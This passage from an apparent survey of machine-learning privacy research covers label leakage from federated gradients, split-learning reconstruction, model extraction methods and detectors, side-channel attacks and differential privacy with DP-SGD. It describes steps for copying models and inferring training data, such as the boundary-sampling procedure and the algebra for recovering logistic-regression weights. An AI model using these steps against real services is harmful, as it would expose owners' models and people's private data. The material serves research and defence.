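where *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a hospital trains on one scan of a malignant tumour, which the model wrongly considers healthy:

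| | Healthy | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence *p* | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Correct label *y* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bias gradient *p* − *y* | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

Confidences lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the gradient is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. The server can therefore identify the correct class from the signs alone, without seeing the scan or knowing what the model predicted.

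The gradients of the last layer's weights contain the same information in a less convenient form. Each is the bias gradient multiplied by a value from the previous layer, so if that value can be negative, the sign of the weight gradient no longer identifies the label. The sign of the bias gradient identifies the label whatever the previous layer's values are.

Participants usually average the gradient over a batch of records, which makes the sign less informative. Suppose an untrained model gives each of the three classes a confidence of about 0.33, and a batch of ten scans has five healthy, three benign and two malignant. The average gradients are −0.17, 0.03 and 0.13. The last two are positive even though all three classes are present. But an attacker who knows the average confidence can subtract each gradient from it and get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the exact share of each class. Later in training,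 the average confidence differs between classes and the attacker has to estimate it.

Raksha Ramakrishna and György Dán had studied this problem of recovering class shares at AISec 2022. According to their abstract, they worked out when exact recovery is possible and proposed four estimation methods for other cases. The methods clearly outperformed earlier ones on four datasets. Recovering class shares is property inference because it reveals the make-up of a participant's data, not the label of a particular record. This can still be sensitive, since class shares may reveal how many of a clinic's patients have a disease or a bank's rate of fraud.

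Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of all updates. The server therefore cannot attribute the class shares to one participant, but it can still estimate them for the whole group.

### Split and decentralised learning

Split learning divides a model between a client and a server. The client runs the first few layers on its private data and sends the results, called activations, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and sends back the gradients the client needs to improve its part. Tanveer Khan and Antonis Michalas reviewed attacks on split learning in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (AISec 2025).

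One of the best-known attacks, published by Dario Pasquini, Giuseppe Ateniese and Massimo Bernaschi at CCS 2021, relies on the client trusting the gradients it receives. The server first trains its own encoder on similar public images, along with a decoder that turns the encoder's output back into images. It then sends the client gradients that gradually make the client's layers imitate this encoder. Once they do, the server can decode the client's activations into approximate copies of the private images. The attack reconstructs training records, but it requires the server to interfere with training and would not work on the finished model alone.

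In fully decentralised learning, participants send updates directly to one another instead of to a server. In her 2023 keynote at AISec, Troncoso argued that a larger attack surface makes such schemes worse than federated ones for both privacy and robustness. In a federated system, one server has access to each participant's update, or only to the sum of the updates with secure aggregation. In a decentralised network, a participant with ten neighbours sends its updates to all ten, and any of them may be dishonest. Each neighbour can also influence the participant's model by choosing what to send back.

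No direct reply to the keynote seems to exist, but earlier work by Edwige Cyffers and Aurélien Bellet supports the opposite view. In *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (2022), they showed that decentralisation can strengthen a privacy guarantee because each participant sees only the messages it receives. Their result assumes that participants add random noise to what they send. Without noise, a neighbour can exploit the exact update. The two positions are compatible if decentralisation reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy but gives little protection by itself. In 2024, Cyffers and Bellet, with Abdellah El Mrini, published attacks on decentralised learning that reconstruct data even from participants who are not the attacker's neighbours.

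### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker wants the model itself. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that many commercial prediction services revealed enough in their answers for an attacker to copy simple models, such as linear models and decision trees. The linear case takes only school algebra. A logistic regression with weights *w* and constant *b* gives the input *x* a confidence *p* such that

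ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*.

The attacker chooses *x* and observes *p*, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 20 features has 21 unknowns, so the attacker can recover them all with 21 suitable queries.

Large neural networks are harder to copy, so attackers may accept less than an exact copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) distinguishes recovering the exact parameters from functionally equivalent extraction, where the copy gives the same output as the original for every input. A third, weaker measure is fidelity, or how closely the copy agrees with the original in tests.

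Exact recovery of deep networks from labels alone is still mostly limited to controlled experiments. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Carlini and colleagues demonstrated their method on a trained network only with white-box access, and a later black-box demonstration used a specially constructed network. One difficulty is that the attacker has to follow the model's decision boundary and detect where it bends, but small measurement errors can look like bends.

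Some services make their models easier to extract by explaining their decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. If the model is linear and "smallest" means the shortest straight-line distance, the change is at right angles to the decision boundary and ends on it, so a single explanation is enough to locate the whole boundary.

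### Boundary sampling

Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, won AISec's best paper award for an attack on image classifiers that starts from random noise. Most earlier attacks trained the copy on images that the target classified confidently, which say little about exactly where one class ends and another begins. Biton Dor and Mirsky instead look for images that the target is unsure about:

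1. The attacker generates 20,000 images of random noise and records the target's confidence scores for each.
2. The attacker keeps the 6,000 images whose highest score is lowest. An image with scores of 0.5 for "shirt" and 0.5 for "coat" is on the boundary between those classes.
3. The attacker makes slightly altered copies of these images until there are 20,000 again.
4. After 30 or 40 rounds, the attacker trains a new network on all the images and the target's answers.

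For larger images, the attack used 10,000 images per round for 140 rounds. The table compares it with Black-Box Ripper, the most accurate of the competing attacks, and DFME, which also requires no knowledge of the training data.

| | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | Ten monkey species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's accuracy | 93.1% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Boundary sampling | 86.3% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
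| Black-Box Ripper | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| DFME | 58.5% | 58% | 61.7% |
| Queries, boundary sampling | 0.62 million | 0.82 million | 1.41 million |
| Queries, Black-Box Ripper | 410 million | 604 million | 86 million |
| Queries, DFME | 10 million | 10 million | 9.16 million |

The savings in queries come mainly from the step-by-step search. When Biton Dor and Mirsky used the same search to find images the model classified with high confidence, it needed as few queries. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 73.9% on clothing but only from 74.6% to 73.7% on CIFAR-10, so the benefit of sampling the boundary varies a lot between datasets.

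The copies are also much less accurate than the originals. With a million queries to each of three other target networks, they reached 55% to 63% accuracy, while the originals reached 77% to 83%. They were more useful for evasion. Altered images that fooled the copy also fooled the original 82% of the time on average, compared with 60% for Black-Box Ripper.

Biton Dor and Mirsky say that the attack can take as few as 4.3 queries per training image. That figure is for the monkey classifier and implies a training set of about 329,000 images. The public dataset has about 1,400, so they were presumably counting altered copies that the model's owner made during training. The attack took about 1,000 queries per distinct photo.

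In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) question the common assumption that extraction spares the attacker from collecting and labelling data. They found that many attacks succeed largely because the attacker already has data like the owner's. Boundary sampling doesn't need such data, but an attacker who could collect 1,400 labelled photos of monkeys would probably do better to train a model on them. The attack makes more sense when the data is hard to get, or when the attacker wants to fool that particular model.

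It also needs confidence scores, since step 2 ranks images by them. A service that returned only labels would block this version. *DiMEx* (2026) tries to avoid wasting queries on noise by starting its search from images that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, can produce.

### Detecting the queries

A service can also monitor its customers for suspicious queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured the distances between a customer's queries and raised an alarm when the distribution of those distances looked unlike that of ordinary use. It detected all the extraction attacks known at the time without false alarms, but *DiMEx* later listed natural-looking queries as its main weakness.

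At AISec 2021, Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner presented SEAT, a detector that looks for queries that are too similar to one another. Its neural network converts each image into a list of numbers and is trained so that an image and a slightly altered copy get similar lists. If an account sends too many similar pairs, the service closes the account. The attacker can open another, so Zhang and colleagues measured how much SEAT raised the cost of an attack as well as whether it detected the attack. The cost rose by a factor of 3.8 to 16, even against attackers who adapted to the detector.

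Boundary sampling might be vulnerable to this kind of detector, because each image it keeps produces about three near-copies in the next round. Biton Dor and Mirsky did not test such a detector, but they suggest that a service could look for unusually many low-confidence queries, and that an attacker could respond by spreading them over several accounts. They also point out that a self-driving car cannot safely refuse to process what its camera sees, so its owner could query the model without limit.

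### Physical leaks and trusted hardware

An attacker who has the device can get information that its official outputs don't include. At AISec 2023, Benoît Coqueret and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of a chip running a neural network and recovered the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its confidences. They used the logits to craft evasion attacks, but the result also matters for extraction, because hiding the scores is a common defence. Sayed Erfan Arefin and Abdul Serwadda's *Music to My Ears* (2024) exploits the sounds of a graphics processor, whose electrical load changes as it works through a network, making some components vibrate audibly.

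An enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner. A company can use one to run its model on a customer's device without letting the customer read the model, and the customer's data need not leave the device. But enclaves are slow for large models and generally cannot use an ordinary graphics processor without exposing the data they send it. In *eNNclave* (2020), Alexander Schlögl and Rainer Böhme put only the model's last layers in the enclave. The earlier layers are public and run at full speed outside it. According to their abstract, accuracy stayed close to that of a model whose layers were all confidential. *GhosTEE* (2025), by Andrei-Cosmin Aprodu and colleagues at Fraunhofer AISEC (a German research institute unconnected with the workshop), addressed the same conflict between using graphics processors and preserving privacy.

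An enclave prevents the customer from reading the parameters but not from querying the model. Splitting the model may make extraction easier, because the attacker knows the public layers and only has to copy the rest. If the secret part were a single layer with 512 inputs and the enclave returned exact confidence scores, an attacker could use Tramèr's equations to recover a working copy from 513 suitable queries. Keeping several layers secret or rounding the scores would make copying harder. The enclave would also have to count queries itself, because the company can no longer see them.

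### Whether extraction is a privacy attack

AISec does not group these papers into sessions consistently. SEAT was in a session on adversarial machine learning, while boundary sampling was in one on privacy. The workshop's calls for papers, including the one for 2026, list "model confidentiality" and "privacy-preserving data mining" as separate topics. None of the four award-winning and runner-up papers in 2026 has model inversion or model extraction in its title.

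Models are usually kept secret for reasons other than privacy. Juuti and colleagues point out that a model is a business advantage and that a thief can use a copy to prepare evasion attacks. *SoK* describes extraction as strictly a matter of the model's confidentiality but still includes it, partly because an attacker can use the copy for membership inference or inversion.

How much an extracted model reveals about its training data depends on what the attacker extracts. Some models store training records among their parameters, so extracting the parameters exposes the records directly. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in 2016 with a model of handwritten digits, recovering parameters that looked like the digits in the training data. A copy that only imitates the target's answers may reveal less, because training one is much like knowledge distillation, which Chobola and colleagues found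 to be a good defence against membership inference. But one of Li and Zhang's label-only attacks trains a model on the target's labels and successfully uses it to infer membership, so such a copy can still retain some information about individual records.

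## Differentially private learning: limiting what any attack can learn

Defences such as distillation, hidden scores and query monitoring have been tested against known attacks, but a better attack may defeat them. Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack can reveal about one record, including attacks not yet invented. It requires adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

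### The definition and its limit on membership inference

Let *M* be a training procedure that uses some randomness, so that two runs on the same data give different models. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The left side is the probability that training on *D* gives a model in *S*, and the right side caps it using the same probability for *D*′. The factor e^ε is the most that one record may multiply a probability by, about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 at ε = 1. The term δ allows for rare outcomes that break this limit. It must be well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*.

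Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, describes the definition as a limit on the attacker's error rates. To see why, let *D* contain the disputed record and let *D*′ be the same dataset without it. Let *S* be the set of all models for which the attacker would answer "member". Then the left side is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and the probability on the right is its false positive rate (FPR), so

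TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The table treats δ as practically zero. Its last column uses the earlier formula for the share of accusations that are correct, with TPR/FPR now at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest accuracy in the coin-flip game | Highest share of correct accusations if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
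| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of members, but at ε = 8 the limit barely constrains the attacker. These limits hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset.

ε and δ only summarize the protection. Each kind of noise has its own curve of the highest possible TPR at every FPR, and this curve can be much stricter than the limit implied by ε and δ alone. For a single release with Gaussian noise, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limit the TPR to at most about 25% at an FPR of 1%. Private training consists of many noisy steps, so its curve is different and researchers compute it numerically.

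### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population, so a model trained with it could still reveal the link between a low dose and the gene variant in Ann's example.

Differential privacy also does not prevent an attacker from stealing the owner's model. The guarantee assumes that the attacker sees the finished model, so an attacker who extracts the parameters learns no more about any record than the guarantee allows.

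The usual guarantee covers one record, but a person may have many. When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes *k*ε for *k* records. If a model is trained at ε = 1 on a dataset with ten scans of the same patient, the guarantee for that patient is therefore only ε = 10. For the same reason, training at ε = 1 gives no useful limit on dataset inference against 1,000 photographs of one person. An owner can instead treat everything from one person as a single record, but this requires more noise.

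### DP-SGD

The standard method, DP-SGD, had precursors in 2013 and 2014, but it became the usual choice after Martín Abadi and colleagues applied it to deep networks at CCS 2016. It changes ordinary gradient descent in two places, clipping and noise:

1. The owner draws a random batch, in which each record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. For each record in the batch, the owner computes the gradient *g*, the direction of change in the parameters that would increase the model's error on that record fastest.
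3. The owner shortens any gradient longer than a limit *C* by multiplying it by *C*/‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is its length. With *C* = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. The owner adds up the gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum.
5. The owner divides by the batch size, takes a small step in the opposite direction and starts again with a new batch.

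After clipping, one record can change the sum of gradients by at most *C*, however unusual the record is, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. This holds for any loss function. Larger batches help because they add more gradients to the sum without adding more noise.

Each step uses some of the privacy budget. If one step has ε = 0.01, simple addition gives ε = 100 after 10,000 steps. The advanced composition theorem, which Annamalai reproduces, gives about 5.3 but adds 10⁻⁵ to δ. The total ε is lower because the privacy losses from different steps partly cancel out. Abadi and colleagues tracked the loss even more tightly, which made it practical to train deep networks this way.

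### How much accuracy privacy costs

AISec's early work on differential privacy addressed narrower tasks. At AISec 2015, Kendrick Boyd, Eric Lantz and David Page showed how to publish measures of a classifier's accuracy without revealing the test data. They also adapted a standard method of private selection to cases with too many options to score them all. The two 2016 papers were about detecting anomalies in a data stream and training across several data holders. More recent papers mostly try to recover some of the accuracy lost to noise, usually by giving the model less to learn.

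In *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2023) made image classifiers smaller. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the clipped gradient does not get longer. The leading private classifier for CIFAR-10, by Soham De and colleagues, had 8.9 million parameters. The new one has 256,000, which makes the noise about one-sixth as long. It needs fewer parameters because its filters also work in rotated and mirrored positions, so it doesn't have to learn a separate filter for each orientation.

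| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | GPU hours (ε = 2, ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, as published | 65.9% | 81.4% | not given |
| De and colleagues, rerun by Hölzl and colleagues | 62.6% | 80.3% | 41.3, 69.5 |
| Equivariant network | 71.8% | 81.6% | 5.8, 6.1 |

The abstract's claim of up to 9% more accuracy with over 85% less computing time compares the new network with the rerun at ε = 2. The gain over the published figures is 5.9 percentage points at ε = 2 and almost nothing at ε = 8. An earlier small model by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had also reached 69.3% at ε = 3. The saving in computing time is clearer. Shrinking an ordinary network of the same type did not improve it much, so size alone does not explain the result. Accuracy is still far below that of networks trained without differential privacy, which score well above 95% on CIFAR-10.

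Three of the papers came from researchers at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and their collaborators, and all three are about linear models. Khanna, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Private LASSO Logistic Regression*, addressed a side effect of noise. LASSO is a way of fitting a model that sets most of its weights to exactly zero, which makes it easy to read and cheap to run. Noise moves those weights away from zero. Their remedy has three steps:

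1. Fit an ordinary LASSO model without privacy, count its non-zero weights, and add noise to the count.
2. Train a private LASSO model, starting with every weight at zero.
3. Keep only as many of the largest weights as the noisy count allows, and set the rest to zero.

The third step causes no further privacy loss because it uses only results that are already private. But the noisy count may be unreliable, because its noise scales with the gap between the lower and upper limits the analyst sets for it. With limits of 10 and 50 and ε = 1 for the count, the typical noise is about 40, as large as the range itself, so the analyst's limits may matter more than the data.

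In *Feature Selection from Differentially Private Correlations*, Swope, Khanna and colleagues (2024) aim to pick the few most useful features out of thousands, such as the genes that best predict a disease. The established method splits the data into blocks, fits a LASSO model to each and privately picks the features selected in the most blocks. But the selected features vary a lot from block to block. Swope and colleagues instead score each feature by its correlation with the target and privately pick those with the highest scores.

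On 19 real datasets, the new method was never significantly worse than the old one and was often much better, mostly at ε above 1. On some datasets, neither had an advantage at any ε. One of these had 2,000 genes but only 62 patients. To pick five genes at ε = 1, the method's theorem guarantees a correct choice only if the fifth score exceeds the sixth by more than about 130, but with 62 patients no score can be higher than 62. Swope and colleagues also centred and scaled the data without privacy. They say this is common in practice but not ideal, and the privacy guarantee does not cover it. They conclude that simple methods can outperform more expressive ones under differential privacy because simple methods need less noise.

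Medical images are a harder test, and DP-SGD badly damaged the liver outlines in Chobola and colleagues' experiments. At AISec 2025, Shiva Parsarad and colleagues presented *DP-Morph*, on segmenting OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Its title refers to a trade-off among privacy, accuracy and computing performance. *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* (2026) continues this work on medical image segmentation.

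The noise may not destroy as much information as the final accuracy suggests. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) compares privately trained classifiers with a simple linear classifier that uses the same networks' internal features. At ε between 0.7 and 1, the linear classifier scored 3.4 to 8.0 points higher on AUC, depending on how the network was initialized. The private networks had therefore learned useful features that their last layers did not fully use. To keep the privacy guarantee, an owner who deployed the linear classifier would have to train it privately too.

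### Whether hiding the intermediate models helps

The usual accounting assumes the attacker sees the model after every step of training. Most owners release only the final model, so the guarantee may be too pessimistic. If so, they could add less noise for the same privacy.

*Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) sets out why, for some models, the privacy loss levels off however long training goes on. The argument compares two training runs that differ in one early record. If the training loss is smooth and convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), a small enough gradient step never moves the two models further apart. If the bowl is also steep enough everywhere (strongly convex), each step multiplies the distance between them by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, only about 0.5% of the original difference remains after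 50 steps, and every step has added new noise, so the privacy loss levels off.

The loss of a deep network isn't convex, but some researchers suspected that the same benefit applied to deep networks trained with DP-SGD, because attacks on the final models usually showed less leakage than the theory allowed.

Annamalai showed with a counterexample that hiding the earlier models does not improve privacy for every loss function. The model has a single parameter, which the loss function uses to store evidence that the disputed record is in the data. Suppose its value is 31.2. The 30 is the evidence so far, and the 1.2 is the latest noisy update. The next step calculates what the 1.2 adds to the evidence, stores the new total in the tens, and replaces the 1.2 with a new update. The final value contains the evidence from every step, so hiding the earlier models adds no privacy.

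Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, so the construction spreads the change over ten billion records, all equal to zero. Annamalai trained 5,000 models on this dataset and 5,000 on the same data plus one record equal to 1. For values of ε from 1 to 10, the leakage from the final model matched the theoretical maximum.

Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether common losses have some property that improves privacy. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot come closer to ordinary training in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024). Their attacker chooses the gradients that the disputed record contributes, assuming that some record could have produced them. Hiding the intermediate models did not improve privacy when the record took part in every step. When it took part in only some steps, the result depended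 on the batch size. Hiding the models again gave no benefit with large batches and a loss chosen by the attacker. When batches were small relative to the noise, they found strong evidence of some benefit, though a weaker benefit than for convex losses.

Shahab Asoodeh and Mario Diaz proved in 2023 that privacy loss can level off without convexity if training confines the parameters to a limited region or shrinks them strongly at each step. Cebere and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for large networks. The guarantee in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026), which covers releasing only the final model, requires strong convexity. For now, the owner of an ordinary deep network has to use the standard privacy accounting.

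### Choosing ε

The definition sets no threshold for how small ε must be. Swope and colleagues treat 1 to 10 as the usable range, but e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

LeBlond, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Transition to Dataset-Level Privacy in ML Models*, suggest letting the data help. An owner has one dataset and usually releases one model, while ε covers the worst possible combination of the two. They therefore ask how much more or less likely this particular model would have been without a given record. In their set-up, the owner trains a model and adds noise to its parameters. The privacy loss of a record is

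β × | ‖*A*′ − *M*‖ − ‖*A* − *M*‖ |,

where *M* is the released model, *A* is the model before noise, *A*′ is what *A* would have been without the record, and β grows in proportion to ε. Ranking all the records by this number gives the model's privacy profile, which shows who is most exposed.

They tested this with logistic regression on the Adult dataset of census records. At high ε the noise was too small to hide which record was missing, and at low ε the models with and without any given record were indistinguishable. The shift occurred over a narrow range of ε, roughly a factor of ten. LeBlond and colleagues conclude that only values in this range are worth testing, because a lower ε reduces accuracy without improving privacy.

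The second half of that conclusion is too strong. At low ε, the difference between the two distances in the formula stops changing on average, but β keeps falling, so the privacy loss falls too. The threshold marks where the loss is already small. Choosing ε by looking at the private records also reveals information about them that the guarantee does not count. Still, unlike a single ε, the profile shows an owner which people face most of the risk.

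According to the abstract on AISec's page for Giovanni Cherubin's 2024 keynote, debates over how to tune private learning get heated partly because the defences are designed to counter "any" attack. Cherubin instead proposed to "first consider the threats, then pick a defence". A hospital, for example, might decide that membership inference is a threat but that an attacker who knows every other patient's record is not. It could then choose how much noise to add based on how well realistic attackers do, and tell patients in plain terms what it protects them from.

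A guarantee against every attack is useful because model owners are bad at predicting attacks, and the guarantee still holds when a better one appears. Three groups published label-only attacks within months of each other, showing that hiding confidence scores does not stop membership inference, though before 2020 an owner could reasonably have thought it would. When a new attack appears, an owner can change a defence on a server but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

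This argument is convincing at ε = 1 but much weaker at ε = 8, where the guarantee in its usual form rules out hardly any attacks. An owner who chooses ε = 8 for better accuracy is relying on something else, such as tests with known attacks or the full curve of error rates. That owner would do better to follow Cherubin's advice and say which attackers the tests cover. If the owner intends to publish the model permanently, a small ε is worth a considerable loss of accuracy.

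### Federated training with noise and encryption

In federated learning, the updates that participants send can reveal their data. If the participants don't trust the server, each can add noise to its update before sending it, but that noise alone has to be enough to protect the participant. With 100 hospitals, the noise in the sum has ten times the standard deviation of the noise that one trusted party would need to add to the sum.

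Encryption can avoid most of this excess. If the server can decrypt only the sum, each hospital can add noise with a hundredth of the required variance, and the noise in the sum will have the full variance. Stacey Truex and colleagues proposed this combination at AISec 2019 in *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. Participants who conspire with the server could subtract their own noise, so the honest ones have to add somewhat more to compensate.

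The drawback is that the cryptography adds training time and data transfer. *HybridAlpha*, by Runhua Xu and colleagues at the same workshop, used a different kind of encryption. It cut training time by 68% and data transfer by 92% on average compared with earlier cryptographic methods, but it relies on a trusted authority to hand out keys. *PROV-FL*, presented in 2022 by Vishnu Asutosh Dasu and colleagues, does not need one. According to its abstract, it combines the updates in a single round of communication, handles participants joining or leaving, and lets the server check that the combined model is authentic.

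### Private training in 2025 and 2026

According to the call for papers of the Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Workshop (2025), the trade-off between privacy and accuracy has improved, but scaling to foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, is still an open question. Differential privacy remains on AISec's list of topics for 2026, though none of that year's four award-winning and runner-up papers has private training in its title.

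A language model can be trained on public text first and then fine-tuned on private data with DP-SGD. This takes less computation than using DP-SGD throughout, and accuracy can come close to that of ordinary training, but the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Hölzl and colleagues cite an objection by Tramèr and others that "public" data can itself contain private information, which the model may reveal. They add that fields such as medicine often have little public data to start from.

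Google took the more expensive approach in September 2025 with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained privately from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, and Google compared its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers individual passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so it strongly protects a secret that appears in a single passage but not a person's address that appears in hundreds.
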